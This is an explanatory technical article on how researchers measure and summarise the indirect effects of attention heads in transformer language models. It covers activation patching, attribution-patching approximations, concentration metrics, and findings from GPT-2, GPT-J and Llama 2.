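# How the indirect effects of attention heads are distributed across layers and heads in transformer language models

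## Attention heads, layers and indirect effects

An attention head is one of several parallel units in each layer of a transformer, the neural network design behind large language models. Heads move information between the words of a text. To find out which heads matter for some behaviour, researchers often measure each head's indirect effect. They run the model on one input, replace that head's activation (the list of numbers it computes) with the one it would have had on another input, and record how much the output changes. Doing this for every head gives a head map, a grid of scores with one cell for each layer and head. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so its map has 144 cells, while Llama 2 70B has 80 layers of 64 heads, so its map has 5,120. It is an open question whether a few heads account for most of the effect, where in the model those heads are, and whether the answer is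 the same across models.

### From tokens to a prediction

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer for translation, with an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the output. Many later language models use only the decoder.

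The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Each layer in turn takes the current vectors as input, computes an update and adds it to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each token position the residual stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

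Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Only the heads can therefore move information from one token to another. In the prompt "The nurse said that", the model computes its prediction at the position of "that", so any information about "nurse" that affects the prediction must get there through a head.

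Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the update that layer $\ell$ makes at the last token as

$$\mathbf{h}_\ell = \mathbf{h}_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_{j=1}^{J} a_{\ell j}$$

where $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ is the residual stream after the layer, $m_\ell$ is the output of the MLP, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of head $j$ out of the layer's $J$ heads. Head maps depend on this sum. Since each head's output enters as a separate term, a researcher can replace one term and leave the rest alone. The model as a whole is not a sum, though. Later layers apply nonlinear functions to the stream, so a change in one term also alters what the components after it compute.

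### Multi-head and grouped-query attention

For each token, a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, a softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to 1, and the head's result is the weighted sum of the values. If the rows of $X$ are the stream vectors of all the tokens, head $i$ computes

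$$\text{head}_i = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_i^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V_i, \qquad Q_i = XW_i^Q,\quad K_i = XW_i^K,\quad V_i = XW_i^V$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key vector, and dividing by its square root keeps the dot products from growing so large that training stalls. A mask removes the scores for later tokens, so a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In multi-head attention (MHA), every head has its own queries, keys and values. The original transformer had eight heads per layer, each using vectors of 64 numbers, and a stream of 512 numbers.

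Vaswani and colleagues describe the layer's output as the heads' results joined end to end and multiplied by one matrix, $W^O$. Elhage and colleagues observe that cutting $W^O$ into one block per head gives exactly the same output as a sum:

$$\text{Concat}(\text{head}_1,\dots,\text{head}_J)\,W^O = \sum_{i=1}^{J} \text{head}_i W_i^O$$

Each term on the right is one of the $a_{\ell j}$ in the update equation.

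Many newer models share some of this machinery between heads, for reasons of speed. A model that generates text has to load the keys and values of all the earlier tokens each time it produces a new one, and that memory traffic slows it down. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, proposed grouped-query attention (GQA), which divides the query heads into groups and gives each group a single set of keys and values, called a KV head:

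$$\text{head}_i = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_{g(i)}^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V_{g(i)}$$

where $g(i)$ is the group that head $i$ belongs to. With as many groups as heads, the formula is MHA again; with a single group it is an older scheme called multi-query attention. On the largest model they tried, eight groups cut the time per sample from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, while the average score on their benchmarks went from 47.2 to 47.1. That is a very good bargain, and *HydraHead* (2026) describes GQA as the predominant choice in modern large language models.

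*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 query heads and 4 KV heads in each layer, so seven query heads share each KV head. Counting from zero, heads 0 to 6 use the first KV head, heads 7 to 13 use the second, and so on. Each query head has its own queries and its own block of $W^O$, so two heads in one group can attend to different tokens and add different vectors to the residual stream. *TransMLA* (2025) therefore writes the output of a GQA layer as a sum over all the query heads. The update equation still holds, and a head map can still have one cell per query head. But intervening on a KV head differs from intervening on a query head's output because, in Qwen2.5-7B, it affects seven query heads at once.

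Each head has a layer index and a head index, which labels it within its layer. Papers often write the two together, layer first. In Zhang and Nanda (2023), *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, "0.10" means head 10 of layer 0 in GPT-2 small, not a decimal fraction. A head's depth is its layer index divided by the model's number of layers, which makes models of different lengths comparable. Layer 5 is at a depth of 0.42 in GPT-2 small but only 0.10 in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Layer 9 of the 28-layer GPT-J and layer 26 of the 80-layer Llama 2 70B are both about a third of the way up.

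### Total, direct and indirect effects

The concept of an indirect effect comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. The definitions used for language models go back to *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), first presented in 2001. One of its examples is a drug that gives patients headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which also affects the disease, so the drug acts on the disease both directly and through the aspirin.

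To measure the direct effect, one can hold the aspirin constant and vary the drug. Nothing comparable works for the indirect effect, because no variable exists that one could hold constant to block the direct path. Pearl's solution was to withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as that patient would have taken with it. Let $x^*$ stand for no treatment, $x$ for treatment, $Z$ for the mediator and $Y$ for the outcome, with subscripts for the conditions under which a variable takes its value. Then

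$$\text{total effect} = E[Y_x] - E[Y_{x^*}]$$

$$\text{direct effect} = E[Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}] - E[Y_{x^*}]$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = E[Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}] - E[Y_{x^*}]$$

The last two are hard to estimate in a clinic, since nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Language models avoid this difficulty because one can run the same model twice, with and without the intervention.

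Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, did this to study gender bias, mainly in GPT-2. The input plays the part of the drug, and a component inside the model plays the part of the aspirin. Their running example is the prompt "The nurse said that". The model gives "he" a probability of about 3.1% as the next word and "she" about 22.4%, so the ratio of "he" to "she" is about 0.14. A ratio below 1 means that the prediction follows the stereotype. Changing "nurse" to "man" moves the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, and the ratio rises to about 13.1. Vig and colleagues define the total effect as a proportional change:

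$$\frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6$$

They divide by the baseline because the ratio varies widely from prompt to prompt. A plain difference would have given a different number, about 13.

Measuring the indirect effect through one head takes a third run, in which the model processes "The nurse said that" but we replace the head's output with the one it produced on "The man said that". The earlier layers and the other heads in the same layer compute what they did before, because their inputs have not changed. Everything downstream of the head can change. If the ratio rose from 0.14 to a hypothetical 0.21, the indirect effect through this head would be 0.21/0.14 − 1 = 0.5, a small part of the total effect of 92.6. Swapping the roles, with "man" in the prompt and the head's output taken from the "nurse" run, gives the direct effect, which is whatever reaches the model's output without passing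 through this head.

| Quantity | Word in the prompt | Head's activation comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | nurse | the "nurse" run |
| Total effect | man | the "man" run |
| Direct effect | man | the "nurse" run |
| Indirect effect | nurse | the "man" run |

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another. The two prompts must line up token by token, and Vig and colleagues kept only professions that the model treats as a single token.

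Vig and colleagues used prompts like the nurse prompt to study neurons, the single numbers inside a layer's representation. To study heads, they used longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", changed "she" to "he", and compared the probabilities of the continuations "was screaming" and "was caring". They replaced only the head's attention weights, so the head mixed the original values in new proportions, whereas Todd and colleagues replaced the head's whole output. Both procedures measure a head's indirect effect, but their results can differ because replacing the weights leaves out any change in the values.

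Pearl shows that direct and indirect effects in general add up to the total effect only in linear systems. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and recovers only with both. The drug's total effect is 1, because the patient recovers when given it and not otherwise. Its direct and indirect effects are both 0, because the drug does nothing without aspirin and aspirin does nothing without the drug. The same thing can happen in transformers, which are nonlinear. A head whose output matters only when another component also changes can score zero when researchers patch it alone, and the effects of individual heads need not sum to the effect of patching all the heads together, although Vig and colleagues found the discrepancy fairly small for gender bias.

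### Induction heads, FV heads and the dispute over head maps

Two kinds of attention head recur in this literature, both linked to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it, which makes the model more likely to predict that token. A function vector (FV) head carries information about which task the examples demonstrate, so restoring its usual activation raises the probability of the correct answer even when the examples' answers are shuffled.

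Induction heads and FV heads are identified using different evidence. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines induction heads by their copying behaviour on repeated sequences. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) scores them by their attention weights on random tokens that occur twice, without intervening on the model. The score for an FV head is its average indirect effect (AIE), taken over many prompts and, in most of this work, over many tasks. A head can therefore be a clear induction head and still have a low AIE on a given task.

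Researchers disagree about how these effects are distributed. Vig and colleagues, Todd and colleagues and, most recently, *Representations in Motion* (2026) report that a small number of heads, mostly in the middle layers, have much larger effects than the rest. In *Steering off Course* (2025), Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested up to 36 models from 14 families and found that the number of heads needed to convey a task varies with the model and the task. Zhang and Nanda attribute part of the pattern to the measurement method, because two common ways of altering the prompt identify different heads in the same model on the same task.

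## How an indirect effect is computed for every head

A researcher makes a head map by repeating the intervention from the nurse example once for each head. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the procedure with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which a model should complete with "Rome" and "Paris" respectively. The researcher first runs the model on the Louvre prompt and caches (stores) the output of every head. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt once per head, each time overwriting that head's output with its cached value and measuring how far the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" move from their values in an ordinary run on the same prompt.

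The choice of prompts limits what the map can show, because a head that gives the same output on both prompts scores zero even if the model needs it. The Louvre prompt picks out heads that deal with the landmark. Replacing it with the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would pick out heads that carry the language of the prompt, and comparing "is in the city of" with "is in the country of" would pick out heads that select which fact to recall. Two maps of the same model on the same topic can therefore differ because they are based on different contrasts between prompts.

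The comparison also needs a measure of the output, and common choices are the probability of the correct answer, its logarithm, and the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer. Some researchers then divide the change in this measure by the gap between the two unpatched runs. In *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, a normalised effect of 1.0 means that patching one component removes the model's whole preference for the better answer. Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of measure can change which heads stand out.

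### The average indirect effect

Todd and colleagues find FV heads using the AIE, a version of this procedure for in-context learning. An intact prompt for the antonym task might read "hot: cold, tall: short, wet: dry, big:", and the model should answer "small". The corrupted version shuffles the example answers, as in "hot: short, tall: dry, wet: cold, big:". The examples no longer show a consistent task, so the model is less likely to answer "small".

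Let $P_t$ be the set of intact prompts for task $t$, $\tilde P_t$ the set of shuffled ones, and $a_{\ell j}(p)$ the output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ at the last token of prompt $p$. Todd and colleagues first average the head's output over the intact prompts, keeping only prompts that the model answers correctly:

$$\bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

They then run the model on a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$, put this average in place of the head's own output, and record the change in the probability of the correct answer $y$. This is the head's causal indirect effect (CIE):

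$$\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$. The AIE is the mean of the CIE over the shuffled prompts of each task and then over the set of tasks $\mathcal T$:

$$\text{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \underset{t \in \mathcal T}{\text{mean}}\;\Big[\,\underset{\tilde p \in \tilde P_t}{\text{mean}}\;\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p)\Big]$$

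The advantage of inserting an average rather than the output from one prompt is that averaging mostly removes details specific to a single prompt's words and leaves what the prompts for that task have in common. However, the head may never produce the inserted vector on any actual prompt.

Averaging over tasks also affects which heads count as strong. In an average over 40 tasks, a head that raises the probability by 0.20 on one task and does nothing on the others has an AIE of 0.005, the same as a head that adds 0.005 on every task. A high AIE means that a head matters across many tasks, and a head that matters on only a few may not stand out on the map.

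Raw AIEs from two models are not quite on the same scale, because shuffling the answers does not always hide the task. On six representative tasks, GPT-J still answered 39.1% of the shuffled prompts correctly, and Llama 2 70B answered 52.3%. A probability cannot go above 1, so if a model already gives the correct answer a higher probability, any head has less room to raise it.

### Restoring a head or corrupting it

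Todd and colleagues take a head's output from clean prompts, on which the model shows the behaviour, and insert it into a run on a corrupted prompt. Many researchers call this denoising. Noising does the opposite, corrupting one head during a run on the clean prompt. Denoising tests whether restoring the head is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while noising tests whether the head is necessary for it. Both measure indirect effects in Pearl's sense, but with the baseline and the treatment swapped.

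Restoring a component and corrupting it can lead to opposite conclusions about whether it matters. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine two components, A and B, that feed a third. If the third needs both, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does nothing because the other is still corrupted. A researcher who only restores components one at a time would therefore miss both A and B. If the third needs only one of them, restoring either is enough, but corrupting only one does nothing because the other is still enough, so a researcher who only corrupts components one at a time would miss both.

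In real models, some heads read what earlier heads wrote, and some act as backups for other heads. Researchers found backup heads in GPT-2 small while studying indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model reads a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom reached the office, Tom handed the keys to" and should predict "Anna". When researchers ablate a head that copies the name to the output, a backup head starts doing the same job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that such compensation makes up for about 70% of the loss, so corrupting a head that has backups might show only about 30% of what it normally contributes.

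The direction of patching can also affect where in the model the strong heads seem to be. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's invented examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in layer 0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in layer 1 combines the two words. Corrupting activations reveals both components, but restoring them reveals only the neuron, because its cached activation comes from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel". In a chain of heads, restoring can likewise attribute the whole effect to the last head. The AIE is measured by restoring, so it may underrate the earlier heads in a chain.

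### Zero ablation and mean ablation

Ablation needs no second prompt. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero, and mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a dataset.

Zero ablation removes everything the head contributes. On the Colosseum prompt, that could include the fact that the text is English or that a place name should come next, so a large effect does not show that the head helps recall the city. Zero ablation also removes any constant part of the head's output. If one number in that output is always between 9.9 and 10.1, patching from another prompt can change it by at most 0.2, but zero ablation changes it by about 10, and later layers may never have received such an input. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, relay a warning that this can break a model even when the ablated component is unimportant. Mean ablation is safer because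 it leaves the constant part in place.

| Intervention | Prompt the model runs on | Head's output becomes | What a large effect indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring | corrupted | its value on the clean prompt | The head is enough to bring back some of the behaviour |
| Corrupting | clean | its value on the corrupted prompt | The model needs what the head carries about the difference between the prompts |
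| Zero ablation | clean | zero | The model needs something in the head's output |
| Mean ablation | clean | its average over a dataset | The model needs something that varies in the head's output |

Researchers often put results from all four side by side as measures of "importance". Venkatesh, for instance, zeroes activations to compare model families, while Todd and colleagues restore heads, so their maps could differ even for the same model and task.

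### Path patching

When a researcher patches a head, the change spreads to everything downstream, but path patching confines it to chosen routes. *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) describes a general method for doing this and credits the idea to the 2022 study of IOI. The method redraws the model's computation as a tree, duplicating any component whose output goes to several places, so that every route from input to output has its own copy of the prompt. Researchers can then feed the corrupted prompt into some routes and the clean prompt into the rest.

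Suppose head A is in layer 1 and head B is in layer 2. A may affect the output only through B, or it may affect the output directly while B also receives A's output and amplifies the result. Unlike ordinary patching, path patching can distinguish these cases, because the researcher can change A's direct contribution to the output while B still receives A's original output.

Each cell in a head map combines the effects of all paths through that head. If head A affects the output through head B, the same influence is counted in both A's cell and B's. Path patching could separate the two heads' effects, but it requires a score for every connection, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its heads, MLPs, input and output. Researchers mostly use it to study heads they have already identified with a coarser map.

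### Attribution patching

Even a plain head map takes a lot of computation. Each head needs its own patched run, so one prompt takes 448 runs in GPT-J and 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. With 100 prompts, the totals are 44,800 and 512,000, and each run of Llama 2 70B takes roughly twelve times as much computation as a run of GPT-J.

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all the effects at once from gradients. Fix the prompt on which the patched run takes place, and let $g(a)$ be the output measure as a function of one head's output $a$, with everything downstream recomputed. If $a'$ is the head's output on the other prompt, the exact indirect effect is $g(a') - g(a)$. A first-order Taylor expansion treats $g$ as a straight line near $a$:

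$$g(a') - g(a) \approx (a' - a)^\top \nabla g(a)$$

One forward pass on each prompt gives $a$ and $a'$ for all the heads, and one backward pass gives the gradient $\nabla g(a)$ for all of them. Each head's estimate then requires only a dot product. To estimate the CIE, one would take the gradient on the shuffled prompt and use $\bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t}$ as $a'$.

Nanda counts a backward pass as about two forward passes, so computing the whole map takes the equivalent of about four forward passes. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, patching each head separately at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes, 30,000 times as many. Nanda admits that this comparison is a little unfair, because a sensible researcher would first patch each head at all positions together, then patch separate positions only for the heads that matter.

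The estimate is accurate to the extent that $g$ is close to linear between $a$ and $a'$. One head's output is a small part of the residual stream, so replacing it is a small change. Nanda found the approximation decent for head outputs but bad for the whole stream. The scores of the heads in one layer add up to the score of that layer's attention as a whole. This does not hold across layers, because the input to a head in layer 8 includes the outputs of the heads in layer 7.

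### Corrections to the approximation

Attribution patching can badly underestimate an effect when the gradient is close to zero, which happens easily with attention weights. If a head splits its attention between two tokens, the weight on the first is $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the difference between their scores. Suppose $s$ is 8 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one. The weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. But the slope at 8 is only 0.000335, so the linear estimate of the change is −10 × 0.000335, or about −0.003, which is too small by a factor of more than 200.

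In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found many such misses when they patched queries and keys in the Pythia models. Their method, also called AtP\*, recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the linear approximation only for the steps after it. This correction is of limited use for most head maps, which show the effects of head outputs. A head's output enters the residual stream after its own softmax, so the flat regions that can distort its score are in the softmaxes of later heads, which AtP\* still approximates linearly.

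Integrated gradients deal with the same problem by taking the slope at several points between the two inputs and averaging. In the example, the slopes at 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 average 0.075, which gives an estimate of −0.75 instead of −0.003. That is much closer to −0.88. Hanna and colleagues built this into edge attribution patching (EAP), a form of attribution patching that scores connections between components. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the embeddings of the clean prompt, $z$, with those of the corrupted prompt, $z'$, in $m$ steps. The score of the connection from component $u$ to component $v$ is

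$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)}{\partial z_v}$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the two prompts, $z_v$ is the input of $v$, and $L$ is a loss, such as the output measure with its sign reversed. Five steps were enough in practice. With plain EAP, adding up the scores of all the connections that leave a head, signs included, gives the head's own attribution score, by the chain rule.

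Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG with real patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. The EAP-IG scores correlated with the real effects at above 0.8 on every task, and the EAP scores always correlated less strongly. But on IOI, which depends mainly on attention heads, circuits chosen by real patching quickly recovered more than 80% of the model's performance, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 60% when the measure was the logit difference.

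Cancellation causes a separate kind of error. A head may push the output up through one route and down through another. Suppose the true contributions are +1.00 and −0.90, so the effect is 0.10. If the linear approximation overstates the negative contribution by 11%, the estimate is about 0.001, and the head looks irrelevant. AtP\* addresses this with a step called GradDrop, which recomputes the estimates with the gradient through one layer at a time set to zero, then averages their absolute values. When the dropped layer carries the opposing route, the head's effect reappears. GradDrop is less useful for averages over many prompts, because the cancellation is rarely so exact on all of them. For attention on a set of prompts, Kramár and colleagues recommend the softmax repair alone.

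The table gives rough costs per pair of prompts, in forward passes, with a backward pass counted as two.

| Method | What it computes | GPT-J (448 heads) | Llama 2 70B (5,120 heads) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | One run per head, plus one on each prompt | 450 | 5,122 |
| Attribution patching | Two forward passes and one backward | 4 | 4 |
| EAP-IG, five steps | About five times attribution patching | 20 | 20 |
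| AtP\* | Attribution patching, the softmax repair, and a backward pass per layer | up to 62 | up to 166 |

This reduction in computation matters most in studies that need many maps. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used EAP-IG to follow circuits through the training of Pythia models, which have 154 saved checkpoints each. Even with EAP-IG, they left out the two largest models because of the compute required.

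Kramár and colleagues work down the ranking of estimates and measure each top component's real effect by activation patching, which exposes any effects that the gradient overestimated. Underestimated components are harder to find, so they also patch random subsets of the remaining components to put a statistical limit on what they could have missed. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, ran a simpler check on the 400 connections with the highest EAP scores. Patching them cut performance by 79% to 86%, depending on the model and task, while patching 400 random connections cut it by 44% to 67%. This shows that the ranking is informative, but also that a large part of the damage comes from disturbing so many connections at all.

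### Measures of concentration and depth

To compare models, researchers have to reduce a head map to a few numbers. Take an invented model with three layers of four heads. On the corrupted prompt it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.10. Restoring one head raises this to 0.30, and three others raise it to 0.20, 0.16 and 0.14. The remaining eight change nothing. The head map is then:

| | Head 0 | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 |
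|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Layer 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |

The heads' effects add up to 0.40, so the top head's share is 0.20/0.40 = 50%, and the top two heads together have 75%. These shares are relative to that sum, which can differ from the total effect. If the probability on the clean prompt is 0.90, the total effect is 0.80, and the top head alone restores only a quarter of it. When heads act through one another, the sum counts the same influence more than once, so it has no clear meaning.

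The number of top heads also has to suit the model's size. Ten heads are 2.2% of the heads in GPT-J but 0.2% of those in Llama 2 70B. Todd and colleagues took the top 10 heads in GPT-J and the top 100 in Llama 2 70B, while Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% in every model.

**Heads needed for 80% damage.** Venkatesh ablates heads cumulatively, in greedy order, and counts how many it takes to destroy 80% of task performance. If the cells of the toy map were additive ablation effects, ablating one, two and three heads would cause 50%, 75% and 90% of the total damage, so the count would be three. Finding the count in a real model requires running the cumulative ablations.

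A low count shows that the model has a bottleneck, not that few heads take part. If ten heads form a chain in which each needs the one before it, ablating any one of them destroys the behaviour, so the count is one. Tigges and colleagues instead measure how small a circuit can be and still keep 80% of the performance, and by that standard the chain needs all ten heads.

**Normalised entropy.** This measure takes the whole distribution into account. Divide each effect by the total to get $p_i$, and let $n$ be the number of heads:

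$$\tilde H = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log p_i}{\log n}$$

A cell with $p_i = 0$ contributes nothing. The result is 0 if one head has the entire effect and 1 if all the heads have equal effects. In the toy model the four nonzero values of $p_i$ are 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, so the result is 1.208/2.485, or about 0.49.

Dividing by $\log n$ is meant to make models of different sizes comparable, but it also makes the score depend on the total number of heads. The same four effects in a model with 5,120 heads would give an entropy of 0.14, although the number of active heads has not changed. Whether that model is more concentrated depends on whether one cares about the number of active heads or the fraction of heads that are active. Li and colleagues instead add up the scores in each layer, compute the entropy over layers, and divide by the logarithm of the number of layers. This gives 0.67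 for the toy model, so their figures are not comparable with an entropy over heads.

**Weighted mean depth.** To find where in the model the effect lies, one can average the layer numbers, weighting each head by its share:

$$\bar\ell = \sum_i p_i\,\ell_i = 2(0.50) + 2(0.25) + 3(0.15) + 1(0.10) = 2.05$$

Dividing the mean layer by the three layers in the model gives a depth of 0.68. If layers were counted from zero, as in most papers, the mean layer would be 1.05 and the depth 0.35. In an 80-layer model, counting from zero instead of one shifts the depth by only about 0.01. The mean can also fall on a layer that has no effect. For example, a model with half of its effect in layer 1 and half in layer 3 has a mean layer of 2.

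These measures assume that no head has a negative effect, but real maps contain such heads. In the small models of *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, ablating most non-induction heads seemed to increase in-context learning. Suppose that a fifth head in the toy model, in layer 3, lowers the probability from 0.10 to 0.02, an effect of −0.08. The sum of the effects falls to 0.32. The top head's share rises to 62.5% though its effect is unchanged, and the shares of the four positive heads add up to 125%. The entropy is undefined because it would need the logarithm of a negative number. The weighted mean layer drops to 1.81, closer to the input, even though the added head is in the last layer.

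One remedy is to use absolute values. The total is then 0.48, the top head's share is 42%, the entropy is 0.59 and the mean layer is 2.21. These numbers make sense, but they no longer distinguish heads that help from heads that hinder. The other remedy is to keep separate totals, +0.40 and −0.08. The top head then has 50% of the positive effect, as it did before. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) similarly divides the sum of the top vocabulary token scores by the total of the positive ones. Separate totals are usually better for head maps because they lose less information.

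Taking absolute values before averaging over prompts gives a different result from taking them afterwards. A head with an indirect effect of 0.10 on half of the prompts and -0.10 on the other half has an average indirect effect (AIE) of 0. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each estimate first, so the same head would score 0.10 on their measure.

Taking absolute values also makes measurement noise look like an effect. Random errors mostly cancel in a signed sum, but their absolute values add up. An average absolute error of 0.0001 per head would add 0.04 to the absolute total in GPT-J and 0.51 in Llama 2 70B, which is more than all the effects in the toy model combined. The effects would therefore look less concentrated in the larger model, even if both models were measured equally precisely.

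Shares, entropies and weighted means depend on the sizes of the effects, and the fast methods have less support for estimating sizes than for ranking heads. Kramár and colleagues tested how well AtP\* ranks components, but not how close its estimates are to the true sizes. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG correlated better with real patching than EAP did, but did not consistently have smaller errors. A list of the top 2% of heads from attribution patching is therefore more trustworthy than a share or an entropy computed from the same scores.

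## The case that a few middle-layer heads carry the effect

Vig and colleagues measured the indirect effect of every head in five versions of GPT-2, from a distilled model with 6 layers to GPT-2 XL with 48. In each version, a few heads in the middle layers had much larger effects on gender bias than the rest. The test sentences came from Winobias and Winogender, two datasets for testing which person a language system takes a pronoun to mean. Each sentence mentions two people and breaks off after a pronoun that could refer to either. There were 160 such sentences in the Winobias development set, 130 in its test set and 44 in Winogender.

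For their main results, Vig and colleagues dropped every sentence with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of those with a positive one, which left 87 of the 160 development sentences for GPT-2 small. This filter makes sense because a sentence without an effect can't show which heads carry one, but it could also make the results unrepresentative. They therefore also measured the heads' indirect effects in GPT-2 small on the unfiltered sentences. The strongest heads overlapped considerably between the filtered and unfiltered sets, and also between Winobias and Winogender.

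They also patched groups of heads, using a greedy search to add whichever head most increased the joint effect at each step. On Winobias, patching 10 heads of GPT-2 small had as large an effect as patching all 144, and the first six heads the search picked were in layers 4 and 5. The table shows the share of heads needed to match the effect of patching all of them, and the three heads with the largest individual effects. Head 5-10 is head 10 of layer 5.

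| Model | Layers × heads | Share of heads, Winobias | Share of heads, Winogender | Three strongest heads | Their depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 distilled | 6 × 12 | 6% | 4% | 3-1, 2-6, 3-6 | 0.33–0.50 |
| GPT-2 small | 12 × 12 | 7% | 4% | 5-10, 5-8, 4-6 | 0.33–0.42 |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 × 16 | 8% | 5% | 10-12, 10-9, 6-15 | 0.25–0.42 |
| GPT-2 large | 36 × 20 | 6% | 4% | 16-5, 15-6, 16-19 | 0.42–0.44 |
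| GPT-2 XL | 48 × 25 | – | – | 16-5, 17-10, 16-24 | 0.33–0.35 |

These shares somewhat exaggerate the concentration because many heads reduce the effect. A few strong heads can therefore match the joint effect even when other heads also contribute positively. The sum of the individual effects differed from the joint effect by only 0.7% to 11.3%, so the heads worked mostly independently and double counting is a smaller concern. In every model except the distilled one, more of the total effect passed through the heads than around them.

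As a control, Vig and colleagues mapped the heads' indirect effects in a GPT-2 small with random weights and found no similar pattern. This suggests that the concentration comes from training, not from the architecture alone. However, the random model has little bias to locate, which weakens this evidence. Its total effect on Winobias was 0.07, compared with 0.25 for the trained model.

The attention patterns of the strongest heads are better evidence that the map reflects something real. In an example sentence, head 5-10 attends from the pronoun to the person the stereotype suggests, head 5-8 attends to the words after that person, and head 4-6 attends to the other person. An earlier study linked head 5-10 to pronouns by looking at attention patterns, without any intervention.

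The result held in two other models that predict the next word, Transformer-XL and XLNet. It was less stable in BERT-family models, which fill in masked words. In BERT-large, the effects looked concentrated or spread out depending on how Vig and colleagues scored the two continuations.

### Function vectors in five larger models

GPT-2 is small and gender bias is a single behaviour, so Todd and colleagues provide stronger evidence for a general pattern. They studied five models with 6 to 70 billion parameters on over 40 tasks, such as giving a word's antonym, a country's capital or the French for an English word. They computed the AIE over abstractive tasks, in which the answer does not appear in the prompt, and kept only those on which the model, given ten examples, beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer. GPT-J did so on 18 tasks. For each task, they averaged each head's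 output over 100 intact prompts and measured the effects on 25 shuffled prompts.

In all five head maps, the heads with the highest average indirect effect (AIE) cluster in the early-middle or middle layers. Todd and colleagues selected the heads with the highest AIE for further tests, taking more in models with more heads.

| Model | Layers × heads | Heads selected | Share of all heads | Where the strongest heads cluster |
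|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 28 × 16 | 10 | 2.2% | early-middle layers |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 × 32 | 20 | 2.0% | middle layers |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 × 40 | 50 | 3.1% | middle layers |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 44 × 64 | 50 | 1.8% | layers 10–20 |
| Llama 2 70B | 80 × 64 | 100 | 2.0% | middle layers |

Indirect effects peak earlier in GPT-NeoX than in the Llama models, at a relative depth of about 0.23 to 0.45. In GPT-J, one of the ten selected heads, 24-6, is outside the middle layers, only four layers from the end.

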